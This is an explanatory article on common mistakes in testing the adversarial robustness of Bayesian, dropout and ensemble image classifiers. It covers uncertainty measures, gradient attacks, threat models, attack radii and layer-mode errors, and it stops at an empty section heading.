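# Pitfalls in Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty-Aware Classifiers

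## What uncertainty-aware classifiers are and how their robustness is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. An uncertainty-aware classifier also outputs a measure of how uncertain it is, so that users can act on the confident predictions and check the others by hand. The main families are Bayesian neural networks, networks that keep dropout switched on at prediction time, ensembles of networks, and conformal predictors, which output a set of candidate labels instead of one.

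Robustness here means resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier err. The word has other uses in machine learning, as Detavernier and De Bock (2025) point out in *Robustness and uncertainty*. They use it for how much error in the learned model a single prediction could tolerate before changing.

Since 2017 many researchers have reported that uncertainty-aware classifiers resist adversarial examples, or at least recognise them by a rise in uncertainty. The evidence for resistance is that attacks failed, but attacks can also fail because of mistakes in the test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses of all kinds, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that later work had quickly shown that most proposed defenses were evaluated incorrectly or incompletely.

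### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A neural network for classification ends in a row of numbers, one per class. These are its logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

With two classes and logits of 2.2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. Only the difference between the logits matters, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying both by ten keeps the same predicted label but raises the first probability to within a billionth of 1.

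Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, to lower a loss. For classification, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, $L = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. This loss is 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when $p_y$ is 0.9 and 2.303 nats when $p_y$ is 0.1.

Even an ordinary neural network classifier outputs a probability distribution over labels given the input, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) noted in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. These probabilities can look like confidences, but they are nearly useless as a measure of confidence far from the training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten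 digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of the noise images, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%.

### Averaging over many networks

An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over weights. Its designer starts from a prior, a distribution that holds before any data arrive, and the training data $D$ turn it into a posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data better. The network predicts by averaging over the posterior, in practice over $T$ sets of weights drawn from it:

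$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t)$$

Each $w_t$ is a posterior sample, and the average $\bar p$ is the mean prediction. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability in $\bar p$. Because the averaging comes after the softmax, a BNN normally outputs probabilities rather than logits.

Nobody can compute the posterior of a neural network exactly, because the network's output depends on its weights in too complicated a way. Some methods approximate the posterior, and others don't use it.

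Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats a setting of the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where low ground means high posterior probability. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its roll for a while, corrects for simulation errors with an accept-or-reject test, records the position and pushes again. In the long run the recorded positions follow the exact posterior, so researchers treat HMC as the reference method. However, it is slow, and *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) puts its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights.

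Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. The designer picks a family of distributions, such as an independent bell curve for each weight, and training finds the member $q$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ from the posterior $p$. This divergence becomes large when $q$ covers weights that the posterior rules out, but not when $q$ misses weights that the posterior allows, so the fitted distribution tends to be too narrow. Li and Gal (2017) warned in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* that the method can severely underestimate uncertainty.

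Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step. Practitioners normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The same image passes through the network many times, with a different random set of units missing each time, and each pass counts as one posterior sample. Gal and Ghahramani justified this in 2016 by showing that dropout training amounts to a form of variational inference. Monte Carlo dropout works on an existing dropout network without retraining, which helps explain why so many of the robustness claims concern it.

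A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several independently trained networks and needs no posterior. In the formulas, each network takes the place of a posterior sample. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) calls this method simple yet effective. According to *VOLTA* (2026), the work that introduced deep ensembles found their uncertainty estimates comparable or superior to those of approximate BNNs. The ensembles also did much better than Monte Carlo dropout on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs of a kind absent from the training data, such as a picture of clothing shown to a digit classifier.

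### Total and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because the classifier has learned too little about similar inputs. For Detavernier and De Bock, aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain even if the classifier had learned the true distribution of the data perfectly. For example, a sloppily written digit that could be a 1 or a 7 stays ambiguous no matter how much data the classifier is trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the gap between the learned distribution and the true one.

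For a classifier that averages over samples, entropy gives a way to compute both. The entropy of a list of probabilities is

$$H[p] = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally likely (0.693 nats for two classes, 2.303 for ten). Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction, and it splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

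The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, describe it as the information about the weights that one would gain by learning the true label. In practice one computes the total, computes the average entropy of the individual samples, and subtracts. What remains measures how far the samples disagree. Three cases with two classes and two posterior samples show how the parts behave:

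| First sample | Second sample | Mean prediction | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same mean prediction and total uncertainty. In the first row, the samples' predictions conflict, so more than half of the total is epistemic. In the second, every sample gives the classes equal probability, so the epistemic part is zero.

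The third row shows the case an attacker wants. If the second class is correct, both samples are wrong, yet both measures of uncertainty are close to zero. Disagreement among samples is only a proxy for what the classifier has failed to learn, and this proxy fails whenever the samples are wrong in the same way.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy and colleagues. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. Changes too small to notice made AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, label a series of different pictures "ostrich". Random changes do far less harm. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right, while adversarial changes about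 a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Later work mostly sets a limit on the size of the change in advance. Carlini and colleagues define an adversarial example as a misclassified input $x'$ whose distance from a natural input $x$ is at most a radius $\epsilon$. The distance is usually a norm of the change $\delta = x' - x$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the common $\ell_\infty$ radii are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). With the MNIST radius, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 can change to any value between 0.2 and 0.8.

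The attacker then wants the change within the radius that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, solves a simplified version of this problem in one step. They began with a linear model, whose output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by weights. If no input may move by more than $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice moves every input by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, a radius of 0.25 and an average weight of 0.05, that is a shift of 9.8, built from changes each of which alone would hardly matter. A neural network is not linear, but over short distances its loss behaves as if it were, and the gradient of the loss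 with respect to the input takes the place of the weights:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

At a radius of 0.25, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Over the full radius the straight-line approximation can be poor. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh at each:

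$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns the image to the allowed region after each step; for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different places with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks with a single set of weights, so their results don't show how well PGD performs on a classifier that averages over random samples.

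### What a failed attack proves

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a given attack. What a user wants to know is the accuracy under the worst change that the radius allows. For $N$ test inputs, with $\delta_i$ the change that the attack found for input $i$, the two stand in a fixed relation:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i + \delta_i) = y_i\big]$$

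The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the label $\hat y$ is right and 0 when it is wrong. The left side is the worst-case accuracy, and the right side is the measured robust accuracy, which is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy.

Suppose a first attack leaves 900 of 1,000 images correctly classified, and a second attack finds adversarial examples for 500 of those 900. The upper bound on robust accuracy then drops from 90% to 40%. A third attack might lower it to zero, but no additional attack can raise it, because the adversarial examples already found still count.

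A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack does not prove that there is none. The search may have stopped early, used a badly chosen step size or followed useless gradients. The last problem is called gradient masking, where the gradients are zero, noisy or misleading even though adversarial examples still exist. Mądry and colleagues conceded that one can never be certain that a given attack finds the worst example. Carlini and colleagues recall that FGSM's inventors proposed it to demonstrate that networks behave linearly and never meant it as a strong test of a defense.

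Even a large number of random tests can miss a rare failure. In an example from the same guide, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker can search for it deliberately instead of sampling at random. Only a mathematical proof can establish a lower bound on worst-case performance.

### Why people expected uncertainty to help

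An MNIST image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and almost every point in that space looks like static. The images that resemble digits lie on a thin, curved sheet called the data manifold. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks behave reasonably only on a very thin manifold around the training data. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier guessed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" that have extremely low probability yet lie close to almost every image, as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objected that this analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. The Goodfellow and Szegedy accounts both place the failures where natural images rarely or never occur.

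In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) used this picture to argue for detection. Moving an image along the manifold changes what it shows, so a 4 gradually becomes a 9 and the correct label changes with it. An adversarial change keeps the correct label the same, so they reasoned that it must push the image off the manifold.

The second half of the argument is that epistemic uncertainty should rise away from the training data. Many different sets of weights fit the data equally well but extrapolate differently, so posterior samples should disagree on inputs far from it. Smith and Gal therefore treated uncertainty as a substitute for distance to the manifold, which nobody can measure well for images. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) likewise expected predictions to become less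 confident the farther an input lies from the training data, as happens with Gaussian processes, an older family of Bayesian models.

It was reasonable to expect that the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network (BNN) could identify adversarial examples, and Feng and colleagues, who set out to test the claims, also call this plausible. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tested a radial basis function network, which gives a class high probability only near a learned centre. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits, so low confidence could help identify the errors. That network was too simple to be accurate on harder tasks, and BNNs seemed to offer the same benefit without the loss of accuracy.

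Other findings gave reason for doubt. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve networks and got an error rate of 91.1%, so averaging alone did little to protect the label (they did not report whether the members disagreed). Li and Gal noted that some attacks keep the altered image near the data manifold by making the change as small as possible. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, reports that Gilmer and colleagues rejected the premise that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than legitimate data, and that in their experiments correctly classified inputs were close to misclassified ones.

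The attack's objective also limits epistemic uncertainty. As Smith and Gal pointed out, an attack that drives one wrong class towards probability 1 lowers the entropy of the mean prediction, which is the total uncertainty, and the epistemic part can never exceed that total. The samples are likely to disagree on average far from the data, but an attacker needs only one off-manifold point where they agree on the wrong label.

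### Claims and re-examination, 2017 to 2025

Two of the first claims date from March 2017. Feinman and colleagues ran each image through a dropout network 50 times, measured the variance of the outputs, and combined it with an estimate of how close the image was to the training data. On MNIST their detector reached an ROC-AUC of 92.6%, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen adversarial image above a randomly chosen ordinary or noisy one 92.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Gal reported that dropout networks kept more of their accuracy under attack than an ordinary network and were very uncertain about the digits they got wrong. They called these results initial and said much more research was needed.

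Later that year, Carlini and Wagner attacked a range of published detectors, including Feinman's. Smith and Gal considered dropout uncertainty a partial exception to the attacks' success, while Feng and colleagues count Feinman's detector as broken. In November 2017, Rawat and colleagues tested four Bayesian methods on MNIST with FGSM. Accuracy fell quickly, but uncertainty rose, much as it did under random noise. They concluded that BNNs could serve as detectors even though their labels were not robust. In March 2018, Smith and Gal extended the detection claim to larger photographs of cats and dogs and argued that mutual information suits the task better than total entropy. Selective accuracy, the accuracy on the inputs left after removing the most uncertain ones, is the natural score for such detectors.

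In 2020, Carbone and colleagues revived claims that the predicted label itself is robust. They argued that with unlimited data the gradients of a BNN's averaged prediction vanish on the data manifold, and they reported high accuracy under FGSM and PGD. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed a training penalty to improve this robustness. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extended the vanishing-gradient argument and cited a growing list of favourable observations from gradient-free attacks and from reinforcement learning. It also acknowledged that suitably crafted attacks easily fool uncertainty-based detectors. Contrary evidence was scarce, though in 2021 Blaas found no difference in robustness between an HMC-trained BNN and an ordinary network.

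In April 2024 Yunzhen Feng, Tim Rudner, Nikolaos Tsilivis and Julia Kempe published their re-examination. They examined the public code behind four of the claims: Smith and Gal's detector, the two vanishing-gradient papers and Zhang's penalty. They then trained their own BNNs with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and two other forms of variational inference, and attacked them on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks targeted the networks' ability to label inputs correctly, flag adversarial examples, and tell OOD inputs from familiar ones.

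Later papers have repeated the detection claim. In October 2025 *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reported that dropout uncertainty rose on landmine images altered with FGSM and PGD, and *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) called the same rise on face images a reliable signal for use after deployment. A few months earlier, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) had attacked an MNIST network's uncertainty estimate instead of its predicted label, and small changes to the input shifted the estimate substantially.

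## State the claim and the attacker before running any test

A threat model defines what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues count it as part of the defense, because without one nobody can test a robustness claim fairly. If a researcher sets no limits on the attacker, a critic can refute the claim simply by replacing the whole picture, and the researcher can dismiss any subtler attack as out of scope. The right threat model depends on the purpose. A company protecting a spam filter from outsiders who cannot access the model needs a different one from an engineer who wants to know the worst case for a car's vision system.

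### What the attacker wants

An attack on an ordinary classifier usually tries to cause a wrong label. Attacks on an uncertainty-aware classifier can have other goals, because people also act on its uncertainty. In this table, the threshold is the level of uncertainty above which the system rejects an input or passes it to a person.

| Goal | Input the attacker alters | Effect the attacker needs | When to test for it |
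|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Familiar | A wrong class becomes the most probable | The system acts on every label |
| Wrong label with low uncertainty | Familiar | The same, with uncertainty below the threshold | People check the uncertain cases |
| Needless rejection | Familiar | Uncertainty above the threshold | Checking is slow or expensive |
| Acceptance of an OOD input | Unfamiliar | Uncertainty below the threshold | The system must filter out unknown inputs |

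The same attack result can meet one goal and fail another. A wrong label with high uncertainty does little harm when a person reviews it, but it suits an attacker who wants to overwhelm the reviewers. The type of error can matter too. The owner of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. Recent work has begun to test several goals side by side. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) runs separate attacks to change a BNN's label, raise its entropy, or produce a wrong label with low uncertainty.

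### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker doesn't know the weights and at most sees the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box knowledge, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A white-box attacker can also do everything a black-box attacker can, so a model that resists white-box attackers also resists black-box ones, but the reverse doesn't follow.

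For a BNN, full knowledge includes the whole learned distribution over weights. Feng and colleagues let their attacker draw 10 posterior samples at each step, while the classifier averaged 100 samples to make its predictions. The particular samples that a classifier draws at prediction time may stay secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the owner can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it through queries, and fresh random draws meet both conditions. A deep ensemble and an HMC network that reuses a stored list of samples make no such draws, so a white-box attacker knows every network in the average.

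### How much the attacker may change

The limit is a norm and a radius. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is common for images, but for binary features, counting how many the attacker flips makes more sense. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they make the score well defined and because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers. Passing is weaker evidence, since a norm limit is unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*.

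Critics must stay within the claimed limit too. If a researcher claims robustness to $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5, an attack with $\ell_\infty$ changes below 0.1 may be worth publishing, but it doesn't refute the claim.

### Attacks made for another network

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, trained an ordinary convolutional network and six Bayesian versions of it. One dataset held German traffic signs of 43 kinds, the other satellite images with or without an aircraft. They computed the adversarial images on the ordinary network and then showed the same images to all the models. At a radius of 0.10 the accuracies were:

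| Data and attack | Ordinary network | Six BNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, PGD | 2.4% | 73–79% |
| Traffic signs, FGSM | 28.8% | 53–60% |
| Aircraft, PGD | 1.8% | 21–28% |

Pang and colleagues listed PGD and FGSM as white-box attacks and concluded that the Bayesian approach remarkably improves performance against them. But the attacks were white-box only for the ordinary network. The BNNs faced transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an adversarial image on one model, the surrogate, and uses it to try to fool another.

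Adversarial images made for one network often work less well on another, even when both are ordinary networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Pang and colleagues didn't include a second ordinary network as a control, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap is due to Bayesian training. Their abstract does say that the attacks were made for a deterministic network, and they left attacks designed for BNNs to future work. Feng and colleagues couldn't check the experiments because no code was public, but they did attack a BNN using its own gradients. That BNN was trained with Bayes by Backprop, one of the methods Pang and colleagues used, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.8% to 5.3%.

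The attacks in Pang's study also changed the images by amounts that didn't match the stated limit. SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries, reduced every model to 3–4% accuracy on the traffic signs, but it changed the images by 0.29 on average, nearly three times the limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed them by only about 0.001 and left even the ordinary network 84% accurate.

*Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) also tested a BNN on FGSM images made for its ordinary counterpart. The remedy is to compute the attack on the BNN itself. If researchers also report results on transferred images, they should name the surrogate and include results for a separately trained ordinary network.

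### One family of attacks taken for all

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone et al., 2020) limits its claim to attacks that use gradients, and its proof that the averaged gradient vanishes holds only in an idealised limit. Wicker and Laurenti, who co-wrote that paper, helped show why the restriction to gradient-based attacks matters in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2020). They and Yuan attacked HMC-trained networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, and the networks kept about 95% accuracy under PGD.

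They then tried a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient. It starts with a set of random changes inside the radius, queries the BNN with each one and keeps those that raise the loss most. It then combines the survivors, alters some of them at random and repeats. This search found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images that PGD had failed to break. PGD ran for only five steps, so part of the difference may come from a weak attack, but the 95% clearly depended on the attack as well as the network.

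Gradient-free attacks also vary in strength. ZOO estimates the gradient by querying the network at nearby points, and Yuan and colleagues found it about as weak as PGD against HMC networks. Two years later, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, which shares Wicker and Laurenti as authors, used ZOO for its gradient-free test because ZOO had worked on other networks with hidden or vanishing gradients. When ZOO failed, the paper suggested that a more accurate posterior may also bring robustness to gradient-free attacks, although the genetic algorithm had already done much better than ZOO.

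Papers that cite a result tend to drop its qualifiers. Feng and colleagues list four papers from 2021, including Pang's and Yuan's, that treat the inherent robustness of BNNs as a known fact. Yuan and colleagues say in their abstract that BNNs have been shown to have favourable robustness, although their introduction restricts the theory to exactly computed posteriors. In 2025, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* described this robustness as "not actually guaranteed".

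Cullen and colleagues argue that most defenses respond to particular attacks, and an attacker needs only one route that the defender overlooked. A claim should therefore list the failed attacks and their settings, and use the wording "resisted these attacks" instead of "robust".

### A radius too small to break anything

Feng and colleagues explain that researchers favour the customary radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, for CIFAR-10) because standard models fail completely there. At smaller radii an ordinary network can look robust too. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) tested undefended networks with several strong attacks. The lowest accuracies that any of the attacks reached were:

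| MNIST radius | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 91.9% | 1/255 | 55.6% |
| 0.05 | 74.6% | 2/255 | 21.2% |
| 0.07 | 40.4% | 3/255 | 5.4% |
| 0.11 | 2.4% | | |

A BNN that keeps 90% on MNIST at a radius of 0.03 has thus done no better than an undefended network.

Results at different radii can't be compared, because accuracy doesn't fall at a steady rate. In the same study, a network trained on adversarial examples was 87% accurate on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 but only 12% accurate at 0.35. The choice of radius can also make a defense look better, even when the code has no errors. Feng and colleagues found that the regularised BNN of Zhang and colleagues kept 44% accuracy under FGSM at a radius of 0.16 but 25% at 0.3, using the original attack settings.

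Even the ranking of methods can change with the strength of the attack. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that Monte Carlo dropout resisted weak attacks but could quickly lose its advantage over HMC as attacks got stronger. *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) compares a BNN on MNIST with a network that assigns belief to sets of labels as well as single labels. Under PGD at a radius of 0.01, the BNN scored 99% and the random-set network 93%. At 0.02, the BNN scored 34% and the random-set network 91%.

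The largest radius in that comparison was 0.05, a sixth of the customary 0.3 for MNIST. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same range. This was enough to reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to 6.6%, but the comparison doesn't show what happens at 0.3. The attack also took only ten steps of 1/255, so it couldn't change any pixel by more than about 0.039, and the results labelled 0.04 and 0.05 are really for smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, the random-set network's accuracy stayed at about 60% from 0.005 to 0.05. The authors attribute this to zero gradients, which are a typical sign of gradient masking.

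The best report is a plot of accuracy against radius that extends at least to the customary value and includes an undefended network of the same design.

### Conclusions drawn from MNIST alone

Many BNN studies use MNIST because the more exact methods take too much computation for larger datasets. Yuan and colleagues left out CIFAR-10 because they couldn't train accurate networks on it with HMC or Bayes by Backprop. MNIST is an unusually easy test of robustness. Most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.3 leaves them on the same side of mid-grey, and a classifier that rounds each pixel to black or white would undo most of the attack. The same rounding would destroy much of what a colour photograph shows. Feng and colleagues say it is widely accepted that many defenses that work on MNIST fail on other datasets.

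Conclusions can change even between MNIST and FashionMNIST, which have the same image size and number of classes. On MNIST, the genetic algorithm beat PGD against every kind of BNN that Yuan and colleagues trained. On FashionMNIST, it beat PGD only against the HMC networks, and PGD was the strongest attack for the other training methods. A researcher who can test only on MNIST should name the dataset in the claim. Some papers still test only on MNIST, as *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* does for its image defense.

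### Robustness to noise and natural shift

Inputs also change without an attacker, for example through sensor noise or blur. Resistance to such changes is weak evidence of resistance to an adversary. Feng and colleagues measured both on a dropout network for MNIST, using selective accuracy averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. The score was 99.97% when half of the test images carried random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, but 24.6% when half were PGD images with a radius of 0.3.

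BNNs don't always handle natural shift well either. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson et al., 2021) tested HMC-trained networks on corrupted images. One of them beat an ordinarily trained network by over 5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, but under the strongest pixelation it scored 44% and the ordinary network scored 69%.

The cause is easiest to see on MNIST, where the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image. The weights attached to those pixels are always multiplied by zero during training, so the data give no information about them and their posterior equals their prior. Each posterior sample therefore gives these weights random values, which disturb the prediction when noise brightens the corners of a test image. Ordinary training penalises large weights and pushes the unused ones towards zero, so noise in the corners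 has little effect on an ordinary network. Izmailov and colleagues explain that many approximate methods also avoid the problem, so a better approximation of the posterior can make a BNN less robust to noise.

They also note that adversarial changes are generally much smaller than natural shifts. Pang's study also found that robustness to attacks did not guarantee robustness to noise. The BNN that scored lowest under transferred PGD still reached 73%, compared with 2% for the ordinary network, but under speckle noise it scored 10%, compared with the ordinary network's 15%. Researchers should therefore test noise, natural shift and attacks separately and make a separate claim about each.

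### When a weaker attacker is the realistic one

Some security researchers object that white-box attackers hardly exist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) discusses network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot see these detectors' gradients, and the detectors are not designed to answer outside queries. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade such a detector. An earlier paper by Apruzzese and colleagues said that "Real attackers don't compute gradients", according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks and found some that would not have served a real attacker's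 goals. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also says it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems.

This is a good argument about where a company should spend its security budget, but it is a weaker defense of a general claim about BNNs, because others will rely on that claim in settings where the weights are public. An attacker without gradients can still do harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would follow much the same strategy, trying random changes and keeping the best.

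A transfer-only threat model is legitimate if outsiders can obtain neither the model's weights nor its outputs, as with a company's internal filter. A query-only threat model suits a service that answers outsiders but keeps its weights private. In both cases, the attacker should know how the defense is designed. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. A fair transfer test therefore lets the attacker train BNNs of the same kind as surrogates.

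An attacker who can query the model can do even better. Yuan and colleagues trained an ordinary network to reproduce a BNN's predictions and computed the attack on that copy. Against the HMC networks on MNIST, this worked considerably better than PGD on the BNN itself. Feng and colleagues consider it an open question how well BNNs resist attackers without access to the posterior. They point out that some developers now derive a BNN's prior from publicly available pretrained models. An attacker could start from the same public model.

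Evaluators who run a transfer-only test should name the surrogates and their training data. For a query-only test, they should report the number of queries per image and whether the attacker sees the label, the probabilities or the uncertainty. In either case, they should also report the white-box result so that readers know how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

### A vague claim and a precise one

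The precise claim below is invented, but it shows the level of detail that a test needs.

| | Vague claim | Precise claim |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | "Our BNN" | A ResNet-18 with Monte Carlo dropout that averages 100 passes per prediction |
| Data | Not stated | The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 |
| Attacker's goal | "Adversarial attacks" | A wrong label with total uncertainty below the threshold, which is set to reject 10% of unaltered images |
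| Attacker's knowledge | Not stated | Weights, dropout rate, preprocessing and threshold, but not the random draws used for the prediction |
| Limit | "Small changes" | $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 |
| Result | "Is robust" | The attacker succeeds on at most 30% of the images |
| Not claimed | Not stated | Resistance to needless rejection, OOD inputs, other norms or natural shift |

Anyone can refute the precise claim by finding successful changes within these limits for more than 3,000 of the images. No experiment could settle the vague claim, because its author can always say that the attack was too strong to count.

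## Set batch normalisation, dropout and input scaling correctly

Before running any attack, the evaluator has to load the trained network and put each layer into the right mode. This is difficult with dropout networks because their dropout layers must stay in training mode at test time, while their batch normalisation layers must switch to evaluation mode. Smith and Gal's detector for altered pictures of cats and dogs had layers in the wrong mode and also scaled the images incorrectly.

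### The two modes of batch normalisation

A network usually processes its inputs in groups called batches. Batch normalisation is a layer that puts each feature inside the network on a common scale. For a feature with value $h$ it computes

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance of the feature, $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ during training.

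The two modes differ in where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from. In training mode, the layer computes them from the current batch. It also updates a stored average each time:

$$\mu_{\text{stored}} \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + \rho\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

The stored variance is updated in the same way. The default weight $\rho$ on the current batch is 0.1 in PyTorch's *BatchNorm1d* and 0.01 in Keras' *BatchNormalization*, where the momentum setting is $1 - \rho = 0.99$. In evaluation mode, the layer uses the stored averages, so its output for one input doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch.

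Batch normalisation often gives similar results in training and evaluation modes on clean images. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) explains that in traditional classification tasks the batch statistics usually converge to the stored ones by the end of training. Good accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't prove that the model is in the right mode.

### How dropout networks end up in the wrong mode

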